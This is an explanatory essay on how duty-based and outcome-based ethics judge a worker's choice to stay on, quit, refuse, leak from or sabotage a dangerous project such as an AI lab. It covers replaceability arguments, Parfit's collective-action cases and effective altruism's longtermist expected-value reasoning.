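# Duty-Based and Outcome-Based Ethics on Quitting, Refusing or Sabotaging Work on a Dangerous Technology

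## What choices does a worker on a dangerous technology have, and how do the two theories judge them?

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. This disagreement between two families of moral theory matters in practice to people who work on something that could cause a catastrophe, such as a nuclear weapon, an engineered virus or a very capable AI system, and must decide whether to carry on.

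Physicists on the atomic bomb project faced that decision in the 1940s, and staff of AI companies face it now. On September 9, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026). Key colleagues who kept their jobs publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). So people who broadly agreed about the danger made different choices about their work.

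### The options

Staying silent and walking out are only two of the things a worried employee can do. Roughly from the mildest to the most drastic, she can:

- refuse to join the project in the first place;
- join, but refuse a particular task;
- stay and object, to her managers or in public;
- resign quietly;
- resign and warn the public, as Coxon did;
- leak confidential information to a regulator or a journalist;
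- sabotage the work, which means damaging, slowing or corrupting it, covertly or by force;
- use violence against the people who run it.

The order reflects how far the worker departs from what an employer can ordinarily expect and how much she wrongs or injures other people. It is a poor guide to how much she would achieve. For example, quietly resigning may change less than refusing one task that nobody else can do.

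People also combine these options. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, considers someone who joins a laboratory developing dangerous biotechnology so that she can blow the whistle if she sees something alarming. The same article cites Oskar Schindler, who combined staying with sabotage. He ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to protect 1,200 of his Jewish workers, and deliberately ran production inefficiently so that the army got fewer munitions.

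### One engineer in a thousand

Suppose an engineer is one of 1,000 staff on a project that she thinks has a 10% chance of killing a billion people. She does not run the project and cannot stop it alone. Some of her colleagues think her estimate is far too high. The project may also bring large benefits if it goes well, which is why sensible people work on it.

A consequentialist first asks what would turn out differently if the worker left, while a deontologist first asks what she would be doing if she stayed and whether it is morally permissible to do that.

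### Judging by results

For a consequentialist, an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative open to the person. The classic version is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who counted only pleasure and pain. Later consequentialists also count knowledge, fairness and respect for rights as good results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. On the classic view, a promise the engineer made when she joined matters only because breaking it would have effects.

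Nobody knows the results in advance, so a consequentialist who has to give advice usually turns to expected value: the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For an act with possible results 1 to *n*, with probabilities *p* and values *v*:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

If only deaths count, the expected toll of the engineer's project is 0.1 × 1,000,000,000, or 100 million. Shared equally among the staff, that comes to 100,000 deaths each. This figure is almost no help in deciding what she should do, because her resignation would not simply remove a thousandth of the risk. She needs to compare the expected deaths under each of her options. Suppose that by staying and objecting she could lower the chance of disaster from 10% to 9.999%. That would save 10,000 lives in expectation. If her skill instead speeds the project up and raises the chance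 by the same amount, staying adds 10,000 expected deaths. The answer depends on an influence far too small for her to measure, and heavily on whether someone else would do the same work in her place.

Consequentialists disagree about whether the actual or the expected results make an act right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice did wrong if actual results are what matter, though she deserves no blame, but she did right if foreseeable results are. The engineer thinks it 90% likely that the project will kill nobody. If it does kill nobody, someone who looks only at actual results will have no deaths to hold against her, however reckless her work was. But she has to choose before the results are known, which is a good reason to use expected results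 here.

*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* explains that the simplest form of consequentialism combines a standard of rightness with a method for deciding, in which people work out the expected value of each alternative and pick the highest. Most consequentialists keep the standard but drop the method. An investor who wants the highest return may do best to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Similarly, if people who calculate expected value tend to do it badly, then by the consequentialist's own standard they should decide in some other way.

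The engineer has reason to distrust her own estimate of the consequences, because her numbers are guesses and her salary and friendships depend on what she concludes. In the vast majority of cases, 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job that does serious direct harm, even when the benefits seem larger. It thinks this is sound advice even for people who care only about consequences.

### Judging by duty

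Deontologists build their theories around constraints, which are rules against acts such as killing or deceiving that hold even when breaking them would do more good. In the standard example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Killing him would save more lives, but almost everyone finds it abhorrent. A constraint governs each person's own conduct, so the surgeon may not murder one patient even to prevent five murders by somebody else. Critics find this paradoxical, because anyone who thinks murder is so terrible should want as few murders as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) concedes that the paradox is still a problem for deontologists. Many deontologists allow people to break a constraint when enough lives depend on it.

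Deontologists also believe a person is permitted to do less than the most good possible and to keep part of her life for her family and her own projects. So the engineer may be free to quit even if she would save more lives by staying and arguing from the inside.

A deontologist deciding whether a constraint covers a worker's job will usually ask whether the worker does harm or merely allows it. On this view, holding a baby's head under water is killing, while walking past a baby who lies face down in a puddle is failing to save it, which is still appalling. Doing harm generally takes far more to justify than allowing it. James Rachels attacked the distinction with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in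 itself no worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Warren Quinn's reply that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, so two acts with no justification can still be equally bad. This seems enough to weaken Rachels's example, since neither Smith nor Jones has any justification.

Engineering work is hard to place in this scheme because the engineer builds things, but the decisions of managers, colleagues and customers come between her work and any deaths. Some deontologists would say that she only enables harm that others cause, and that strict prohibitions do not cover enabling. On their view, if terrorists will otherwise kill his family, a man may drive them to the place where they will kill a policeman, but he may not shoot the policeman himself. Others, such as Barry and Øverland, treat enabling as a separate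 category. They think a person must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. They had in mind cases like pulling away a safety net, so their category applies only loosely to a salaried engineer.

A worker has a weaker defence if she argues that somebody else would do the job anyway. The philosopher Howard-Snyder imagines Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, even though the prisoner would have died without him.

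Deontologists also distinguish harm that a person intends from harm that she only foresees. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. A tactical bomber hits a military target, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians nearby. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, condemn the terror bomber and may excuse the tactical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists their conditions. The act must be acceptable in itself. The person must intend only the good effect, and must not use the bad effect to achieve it. The good must be large enough to make up for the harm. Plausible versions add that she must try to keep the harm small, even if that means accepting some loss or risk herself.

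Presumably nobody on the engineer's project wants a billion deaths, so she does not share the terror bomber's guilt, but that does not by itself justify her work. A doctor may not treat kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine and excuse himself by saying he only foresaw the death. The engineer would need to show that the project's benefit is in proportion to a one-in-ten chance of a billion deaths, and that she had looked for a safer way to get it. The distinction between intending and foreseeing harm is a greater problem for people who take the most drastic options on the list. A saboteur who lies to her colleagues uses the lie as a means of stopping the project, and someone who kills its director to stop it intends that death.

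The 10% risk is a difficulty that deontologists have only recently begun to work on. Constraints such as "do not kill" are easiest to state when the outcome is certain. It is much less clear what they imply about an act that will probably harm no one but may kill a billion people. A deontologist could treat the work as a kind of killing, as a separate wrong of recklessness, or as permissible below some level of risk, and needs to choose among these before telling the engineer to stop.

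Virtue ethicists start from character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), they treat traits such as honesty as basic, whereas consequentialists define virtues as traits that produce good results, and deontologists define them as the traits of people who reliably fulfil their duties. Virtue ethicists would ask what an honest, courageous engineer with practical wisdom would do in her place. Practical wisdom is the ability, gained through experience, to see which features of a situation matter most.

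### Why either theory can tell her to quit or to stay

People do not divide neatly into deontologists who quit and consequentialists who stay. For example, people of all moral persuasions admire Schindler for what he did inside a munitions factory.

A consequentialist should tell the engineer to leave if her skills are scarce and the project would slow down without her, or if people would take a public warning from her seriously. 80,000 Hours also lists some less obvious harms of doing harmful work: it can damage a person's reputation and, over time, her character, and it makes the job look respectable to others who will not try to use it for good. But the consequentialist should tell her to stay if her successor would care less about safety, or if her objections persuade managers to run a test they would otherwise skip. Two people with identical values could therefore give her opposite advice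 because they disagree about how her boss would act.

The familiar duty-based argument for leaving is that the worker must not take part in killing. The duty-based argument for staying gets less attention. If she merely enables harm, and no strict prohibition applies, a deontologist may let her weigh good against bad much as a consequentialist would. Her past work may even oblige her to stay. In a case from the literature on doing and allowing, a woman poisons a teapot in the morning, and a man will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. Intuitively, she must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning, because he will otherwise die by her own earlier act. An engineer who has built a dangerous component, and who knows better than anyone how to make it safe, is in a similar position. If she walks away, she leaves other people exposed to a danger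 she created. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the poisoner may not run over an unconscious man on a narrow road to deliver her warning in time, so a duty to repair old harm does not justify doing new harm.

The two theories differ more clearly over what should change a worker's mind about whether to quit. Suppose she learns that a careless engineer would replace her. A consequentialist would treat this as a strong reason to stay, but a deontologist who already considers the work wrong would not accept it as an excuse. They also judge sabotage differently. The consequentialist has to work out whether it would backfire, while the deontologist objects to the deception and the damage before considering the results.

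### What philosophers believe

The engineer will find no professional consensus to lean on. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put 100 questions to English-speaking philosophers around the world, and 1,785 took part. One question asked which approach to ethics they accepted or leaned towards. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these figures for the 1,741 who answered it:

| Answer | All who endorsed it | Endorsed it alone |
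|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 36.99% | 25.04% |
| Deontology | 32.05% | 19.70% |
| Consequentialism | 30.56% | 21.42% |
| Other | 33.83% | – |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers. Deontology is slightly ahead of consequentialism in that column but slightly behind it among people who picked a single theory, so neither is clearly the experts' choice. Specialists may lean a little more towards duty. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D’Alessandro interprets the same survey as showing that deontology is perhaps the most popular theory among professional ethicists.

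The philosophers' answers about particular cases reveal more than the labels. In one case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the survey, 63.42% favoured turning it and 13.31% opposed it. In another case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Here 21.95% favoured pushing him and 56.03% opposed it. Both actions kill one person to save five, but at least two in five of these philosophers favoured turning the trolley without endorsing the push.

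## How does an outcome-based theory weigh staying against quitting?

Many people in the engineer's position would say that leaving would change very little, because the company would hire somebody else. This argument appeals to replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do a person's work if that person did not. It is the main outcome-based case for staying on a dangerous project, and it depends heavily on facts about hiring that few workers can check.

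### "If I don't, someone else will"

The classic discussion is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses it. Glover thinks this excuse is very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, though most of us are reluctant to take it seriously because a hired killer or someone running a gas chamber could use it too.

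Applied to the engineer, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The effect of her leaving is the difference between what happens if she leaves and what happens if she stays.
2. If she leaves, the company will fill her post.
3. Her successor will do nearly the same work, and so create nearly the same risk.
4. So her leaving removes only a small part of the risk that her work creates.
5. If she would have been more careful than her successor, her leaving may even add to the risk.

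Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a good argument for the first step, which is philosophical. Four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred miners out of a flooding shaft. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. Going elsewhere saves more lives, because the other four will save the miners anyway. But if the fifth person counts an equal share of the credit for the miners, joining them seems better, since twenty lives is more than ten, and the ten other people die. The engineer makes the same mistake when she judges her choice by her thousandth share of the risk.

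William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, applied the same reasoning to whole careers. In the main example of MacAskill (2013), *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, a graduate called Sophie could take a charity job in which she would save ten lives a week. The next applicant would save nine, so Sophie would add only one. MacAskill also applied the argument to harmful jobs, because he wanted to defend people who take lucrative jobs in order to give the money away, and some of those jobs do harm. If Sophie turned down a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company, someone else would take it and produce the carbon dioxide, because more people want such jobs than can have them. The typical petroleum engineer also cares less about emissions than she does. MacAskill concludes that by taking the job she makes nobody worse off, and that the people who receive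 her donations gain.

Staying is harder to justify when a replacement would harm different people. A trader who speculates on wheat can hurt the global poor by making prices less stable, and because her trades differ from her successor's, she harms some people her successor would not. MacAskill compares her to the bystander who turns the trolley, provided she does less harm than her successor would. If she does as much harm or more, she is closer to the tactical bomber and needs a much larger benefit to justify the job. The engineer's project threatens a billion people whoever works on it, so her case is closer to the petrochemical one.

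MacAskill also appeals to Oskar Schindler, arguing that we think Schindler was right to run his factories even if he could instead have escaped and saved far fewer people. But Schindler controlled his factories' output and could count the workers he protected, while an engineer who is one of 1,000 staff has no such control and can't count the people they protect.

In the Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a critic objects that replaceability by itself could justify any job, even dropping a nuclear bomb. MacAskill does exclude "reprehensible" careers such as hit man or concentration camp guard, partly on the grounds that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work and would lose her influence over others if she did. The critic replies that people who do terrible things usually think of themselves as good. In a comment on the article, Richard Yetter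 Chappell suggests excluding jobs that involve gross violations of rights. That is a sensible limit, but it is a deontological one, and someone who cares only about results has to base the limit on results.

Glover first rejects the retort "what if everyone did that?" The scientist can describe his act fully by saying that he is a qualified biologist accepting a job that an equally qualified biologist would otherwise accept. If everyone in exactly that position did the same, the outcome would be no worse.

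Glover thinks a better reply is that the scientist has left out the side effects. He could spend the time on useful research instead, which the other candidates might not do. By taking the job he makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and by refusing on principle he does a little to improve the moral climate of science. He can still campaign against such research from inside the laboratory, but he will look like a hypocrite. If he plans to work as slowly as he can without getting sacked, he will have to lie for years, and he may find it hard not to lie outside work too.

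These considerations will often make refusing the better choice, but Glover admits that they will not always do so. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do best to take the job. In that case, Glover says, he should accept the conclusion, though it may be better not to publicise it.

### A formula for resigning

The engineer can put the successor and the main side effects into one expression:

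Fall in risk if she resigns = *c*(1 − *r*) + *s* − *v*

- *c* is her work's contribution to the risk: how much lower the chance of disaster would be if nobody did it.
- *r* is the share of that contribution that a successor would supply.
- *s* is the amount by which her warning would lower the risk, if she leaves and speaks out.
- *v* is the amount by which she would lower the risk by staying, through objections and safer designs, over and above what her successor would manage.

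If the result is positive, resigning makes disaster less likely. A fuller version would add the good she could do in her next job.

Suppose that *c* is 10 in 100,000, that a successor would supply nine-tenths of it, that her warning would cut the risk by 2 in 100,000, and that she could cut the risk by 5 in 100,000 if she stayed. The fall in risk from resigning is then 1 + 2 − 5, or −2 in 100,000, so resigning would raise the risk slightly. Since a disaster would kill a billion people, that means 20,000 more expected deaths. Each of the other rows of this table changes one input. All the figures except *r* and the deaths are in parts per 100,000.

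| Case | *c* | *r* | *s* | *v* | Fall in risk if she resigns | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 20,000 more |
| More effective warning | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 60,000 fewer |
| Harder to replace | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20,000 fewer |
| More reckless successor | 10 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 | −5 | 50,000 more |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real ones well, yet they determine whether staying or quitting comes out better. With the other starting figures unchanged, the two options are equal when *r* is 0.7. To choose between them, the engineer would have to know whether her successor would supply more or less than 70% of her contribution to a disaster that has never happened.

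Her dispute with colleagues about the overall danger need not change whether she should leave. If she has overestimated *c*, *s* and *v* tenfold, the sign stays the same and only the stakes shrink, to 2,000 expected deaths. So she and a colleague could disagree wildly about the chance of catastrophe and still agree that she should leave, provided they agree about how easily the company could replace her and whether people listen to her more inside it than they would outside. She is also likely to overestimate *v*, since most people like to think that their presence improves things.

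Consequentialists do not treat this ignorance as a reason to delay the decision. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) describes rescuers who do not know which of two shafts holds some trapped miners, and who must close one of three floodgates before they can find out. Closing the first gate saves ten miners if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. If the two shafts are equally likely, the rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know another gate would save one more. The engineer may have a similar option, such as asking for a transfer to work that makes the project safer and does little to speed it up. That might be the second-best option whether or not she is easy to replace, and still be the best choice while she does not know.

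### Would someone else really do the work?

Much of the case for staying rests on a high value of *r*, and defenders of that assumption have become less confident in it. 80,000 Hours, the charity that had done much to popularise the idea of replaceability, told readers to give it less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It noted that someone who fits a job well is probably not especially replaceable. It also said that people need a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors, to be confident that replacement makes a job unimportant.

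MacAskill's assumption is most plausible where hundreds of good applicants compete for each post at the going wage. The employer can then fill a vacancy in weeks, and *r* is close to 1. If only a few dozen people in the world can do the work, and most of them already have jobs they like, the post may stay empty for a year.

Most labour markets lie somewhere between the two. Economists study them through elasticities, as Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, points out. The elasticity of supply is how strongly the number of people willing to do a job responds to pay, and the elasticity of demand is how strongly the number an employer wants to hire responds to it. In the simplest textbook model, a worker who withdraws from the market pushes pay up slightly. The higher pay attracts some newcomers, and it also leads employers to give up on some posts. The newcomers replace this share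 of her work:

*r* = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 0.5 (ignoring its minus sign), *r* is two-thirds. If the engineer resigned, she would then lower the risk by about 0.3 in 100,000, which is practically breaking even. The model assumes that workers are interchangeable, so it fits routine engineering better than research.

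The effect of quitting also depends on where the successor comes from. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in Sophie's case. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, describes one complication as the Iteration Effect, in which the successor leaves another post, someone else fills that one, and so on. If the engineer's successor comes from an equally dangerous rival project, the rival loses a worker, and the total risk falls by more than *r* indicates. If the successor comes from an institute that works on preventing such disasters, the risk falls by less and may rise.

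Replacement is least certain for people with unusual ideas. Alec Radford led OpenAI's early work on GPT, the line of language models behind ChatGPT, when few other researchers were pursuing that approach. If he had done something else, a rival might have had the same idea a month later, or it might have taken years. Even if someone else eventually does everything the engineer would have done, her leaving delays the work, and the value of that delay depends on whether anyone uses the time to make the technology safer.

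Defenders of staying can reasonably reply that the successor may be worse. The people who resign over a danger are usually those who take it most seriously, so their replacements will on average take it less seriously. A consequentialist would similarly argue that Bernard Williams's chemist George should take a job in a weapons laboratory, because doing so would keep out a more zealous rival. In the formula, a reckless successor raises *r* above 1. But a successor who worries less about safety and is also a much weaker engineer may add less to the danger than she did, at least when the product is dangerous because of its capability.

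### When many people could leave together

A value of *r* that is right for one engineer can be badly wrong for three hundred. A company with a list of good applicants can easily replace one person, but the list runs out if many leave. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 staff resign together, that the company can replace only 30% of their contribution, and that the other starting figures still hold for each of them. Each departure then lowers the risk by 7 + 2 − 5, or 4 in 100,000. Together they cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 8.8%, or 12 million fewer expected deaths. This assumes that the effects add up, which is doubtful for the warnings because the three-hundredth open letter will get less attention than the first.

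So each of the 300 might correctly calculate that quitting alone would do harm, and stay, even though they would do far more good if they all quit. Parfit discusses cases with this structure in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people can each do A or B. The outcome is best if both do B, second best if both do A, and bad if they do different things. When both do A, each has done the best he can, given what the other did, yet they have missed the best outcome. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Someone who has done the best he can alone should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better, and whether he could persuade the others.

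Parfit drew a similar lesson from a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. He argued in 1984 that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. This may not apply to a replaceable engineer, because both gunmen fire, while the engineer's would-be successor has so far done nothing.

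Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why a consequentialist might be uneasy about group duties. It is unclear whether the engineer, as one member of the group, inherits its duty to act, or what she should do if that duty conflicts with her duty as an individual. If the other 299 will stay whatever she does, knowing that the group ought to leave does little to help her decide what to do.

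By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind, and he wrote in an unfinished draft that the mistake had been his own. He now thought it was enough to consider the expected effects of single acts, as long as people count all of them, including the effects on what others do. If two gunmen agree in advance to shoot the same person, each makes it more likely that the other will shoot. If neither knows about the other, each has every reason to expect that he is shortening a life. Other philosophers kept debating Parfit's original view. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson denied that consequentialists go wrong by ignoring sets of acts, while Eggleston defended Parfit's earlier view but thought it committed Parfit to saying that mere participation can matter morally.

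For the engineer, the later view me​ans that she should estimate the chance that others will follow her.

In the earlier example of the 300, she raises the risk by 2 in 100,000 if she quits alone. If her quitting leads the other 299 to quit too, together they lower it by 1,200 in 100,000. On those figures, she should quit if the chance of the others following her is more than about 1 in 600. Better still, she could ask her colleagues to sign a pledge to resign once 300 people have signed it, which removes the danger of leaving alone.

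One way this could happen is through what Glover calls a spiral, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. He warns that it is hard to tell where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow. Spirals do not always favour leaving, because if the most worried employees go first, those who remain may find it harder to object, and the next objector may give up sooner.

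### Small effects and small chances

Ignoring a difference as small as 2 in 100,000 is another of the five mistakes Parfit identifies. When the stakes are very high or people run a risk very often, he says, each small chance should go into the calculation at its true size. It may be silly to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should certainly worry about the same chance of killing a million. A reactor also has many components and runs for many days, so if engineers ignored every risk of that size, there would soon be a catastrophe.

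This seems right, but it makes the engineer's calculation less stable. A 1-in-600 chance of starting a mass resignation was enough to reverse the answer above. But if staying gives her a 1-in-10,000 chance of persuading the directors to cancel the project, that lowers the risk of disaster by 1 in 100,000, which saves 10,000 lives in expectation. She cannot tell a 1-in-10,000 chance from a 1-in-100,000 chance by thinking about it, and she can probably imagine several such possibilities for either choice.

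The remaining mistakes Parfit identifies concern effects that are certain but tiny. His examples are based on one of Glover's, in which 100 hungry bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, a loss nobody would notice. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, we should count each contribution as a fraction of the noticeable harm, never as zero. In Parfit's version, each of a thousand torturers raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Shrader-Frechette (1987), writing with the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak in mind, agrees that such effects count but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable.

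The bean example models pollution well, but not a project that either causes a disaster or does not. Glover contrasts it with elections, where a vote changes nothing unless it decides who wins. The engineer's choice may be similar, because the company might carry on as before until it had lost some critical number of specialists, and then have to stop.

Kagan's answer to cases with hidden thresholds appeals to expected value. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes it before attacking it. A shopper who buys one chicken almost certainly has no effect on how many chickens farmers raise. But there must be some number *T* such that every *T*th purchase triggers an order for another *T* chickens. The shopper has a 1 in *T* chance of making the purchase that triggers the order, so the expected effect is:

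(1 ÷ *T*) × *T* = 1 chicken

She does not need to know what *T* is. If the same reasoning held for resignations, the engineer could treat her own resignation as having the average effect of all such resignations, whatever the critical number was.

Budolfson replies that people can often tell that they are far from a threshold. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 5,000 more the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, each customer should expect to cause about one extra shirt. But the chance that a given customer takes sales past 18,000 is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is close to zero. Budolfson thinks Kagan's argument therefore fails, as does essentially the same argument made earlier by Singer and Norcross.

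This is a convincing criticism of the general formula, but not of expected value itself. Kagan's shortcut works only for someone who has no idea where the threshold lies. Suppose that a project needs 20 specialists like the engineer to keep running. If it employs 35 and loses two or three a year, her departure will almost certainly change nothing, and her decision depends on whether she would achieve more by warning people outside or by objecting inside. If it employs exactly 20 and has been advertising for more for months, her leaving could halt the work, at least until the company replaces her. She should therefore find out how thinly staffed her team is before she relies on an average.

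## How did effective altruism spread outcome-based reasoning about catastrophe?

The reasoning behind calculations like the engineer's is decades older than effective altruism. Effective altruists took such calculations from philosophy journals and used them to choose charities, then careers, and then which disasters to prevent. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that many of them have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they think AI could do either great good or great harm. So some of the people now deciding whether to quit an AI company learned to think about careers by calculating outcomes.

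### From a drowning child to human extinction

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million refugees destitute in East Bengal. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that richer countries could prevent most of this suffering but had not decided to. He held that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to save the child, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer thought it made no moral difference if the child was thousands of miles away, or if millions of others could also help. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement.

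Singer is a utilitarian, but a deontologist can accept this principle, because he allowed that people might be excused from helping if it meant doing something wrong in itself. He asked people to give up luxuries, and nothing in the principle permits them to steal in order to donate.

Parfit extended the concern to people who do not exist yet. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the surviving 1% could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who ever lives.

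### Bostrom's arithmetic

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than the speed of technological development. A very advanced civilisation could sustain happy lives across the reachable universe, and every year of delay in getting there loses an enormous number of them. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay wastes only a small part of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom estimated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut existential risk by a single percentage point.

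Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a more cautious version that leaves out space travel. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, that a billion people can live on it at any one time, and that each lives for a century. Then the number of future lives is:

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose someone reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million. The expected gain is:

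10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is 100 million lives, a hundred times as many as someone would save by rescuing a million people for certain. If people also settle other star systems and run minds on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives, and even far smaller reductions in risk outweigh any ordinary good deed.

In the previous section's starting example, the engineer's resignation raised the risk by 2 in 100,000, adding 20,000 expected deaths, because the project lost her objections and safer designs. If her project threatened everyone instead of a billion people, Bostrom's cautious figure would raise the expected loss to 200 billion lives. The larger figure multiplies the effects of staying and quitting on the risk equally, so it does not help her choose between them. It matters when she weighs the risk against something else, such as a promise, her family's income or a lie to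 her manager. If only expected lives count, none of those is large enough to affect what she should do.

Two books brought these ideas to a wider public. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, including a one in ten chance from AI that does not share human values. Ord appealed both to the number of future people and to what we owe earlier generations, who handed down a civilisation that we could ruin. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) made the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. He argued that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can improve their lives.

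### Objections to the arithmetic

Many philosophers deny that failing to create happy people is bad in the way that killing people is. After extinction, nobody would be left to regret the 10¹⁶ lives that were never lived. Longtermists reply that most of us care what happens to people who are not yet born, for example when we worry about nuclear waste. But that example concerns people who will exist anyway, so it doesn't settle whether it would be a loss if no one existed in the future. The dispute may matter less for AI than it seems, because a 10% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to worry without counting future people.

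Another objection is that the arithmetic makes people fanatical about tiny probabilities. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises to return the next day with an astronomical reward. If the promised reward is big enough, expected value seems to favour handing over the wallet. Longtermists often answer that a one-in-ten risk is not tiny. That is a good answer for a government, but an individual worker might change the risk by only 1 in 100,000 or much less, and she cannot measure the change, so the objection still has some force in her case.

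Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, accepts expected value and questions the size of the future. If the risk of extinction is high in this century and stays high, humanity probably won't last long enough to have 10¹⁶ descendants. In his simplest model, where the risk is *r* in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. Ord's one in six then gives five centuries. With Bostrom's billion lives per century, a reduction of 1 in 100 million in this century's risk is worth:

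(10⁻⁸ ÷ ⅙) × 10⁹ = 60 lives

The same small reduction can therefore be worth almost anything:

| Assumption | Expected lives saved by a 1-in-100-million cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|
| One-in-six risk in every century | 60 |
| Only the 8 billion people alive now count | 80 |
| A billion safe years on Earth | 100 million |
| Bostrom's 10⁵² lives | 10⁴⁴ |

Ord would reject the first row because he thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer afterwards. He may be right, but Bostrom's cautious figure requires the risk to fall to around 1 in 10 million per century and stay there, and it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have for that today. It therefore seems right to treat the larger numbers as a reason to take extinction seriously, but not as inputs to a career decision.

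### From donations to careers

Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most effective. Development economists had already run randomised trials of anti-poverty and health programmes (Scharpf, 2026, *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*), so these early efforts could draw on good evidence. Nobody can run a randomised trial of preventing extinction, so people who moved from malaria to existential risk still compared expected benefits but had far less data.

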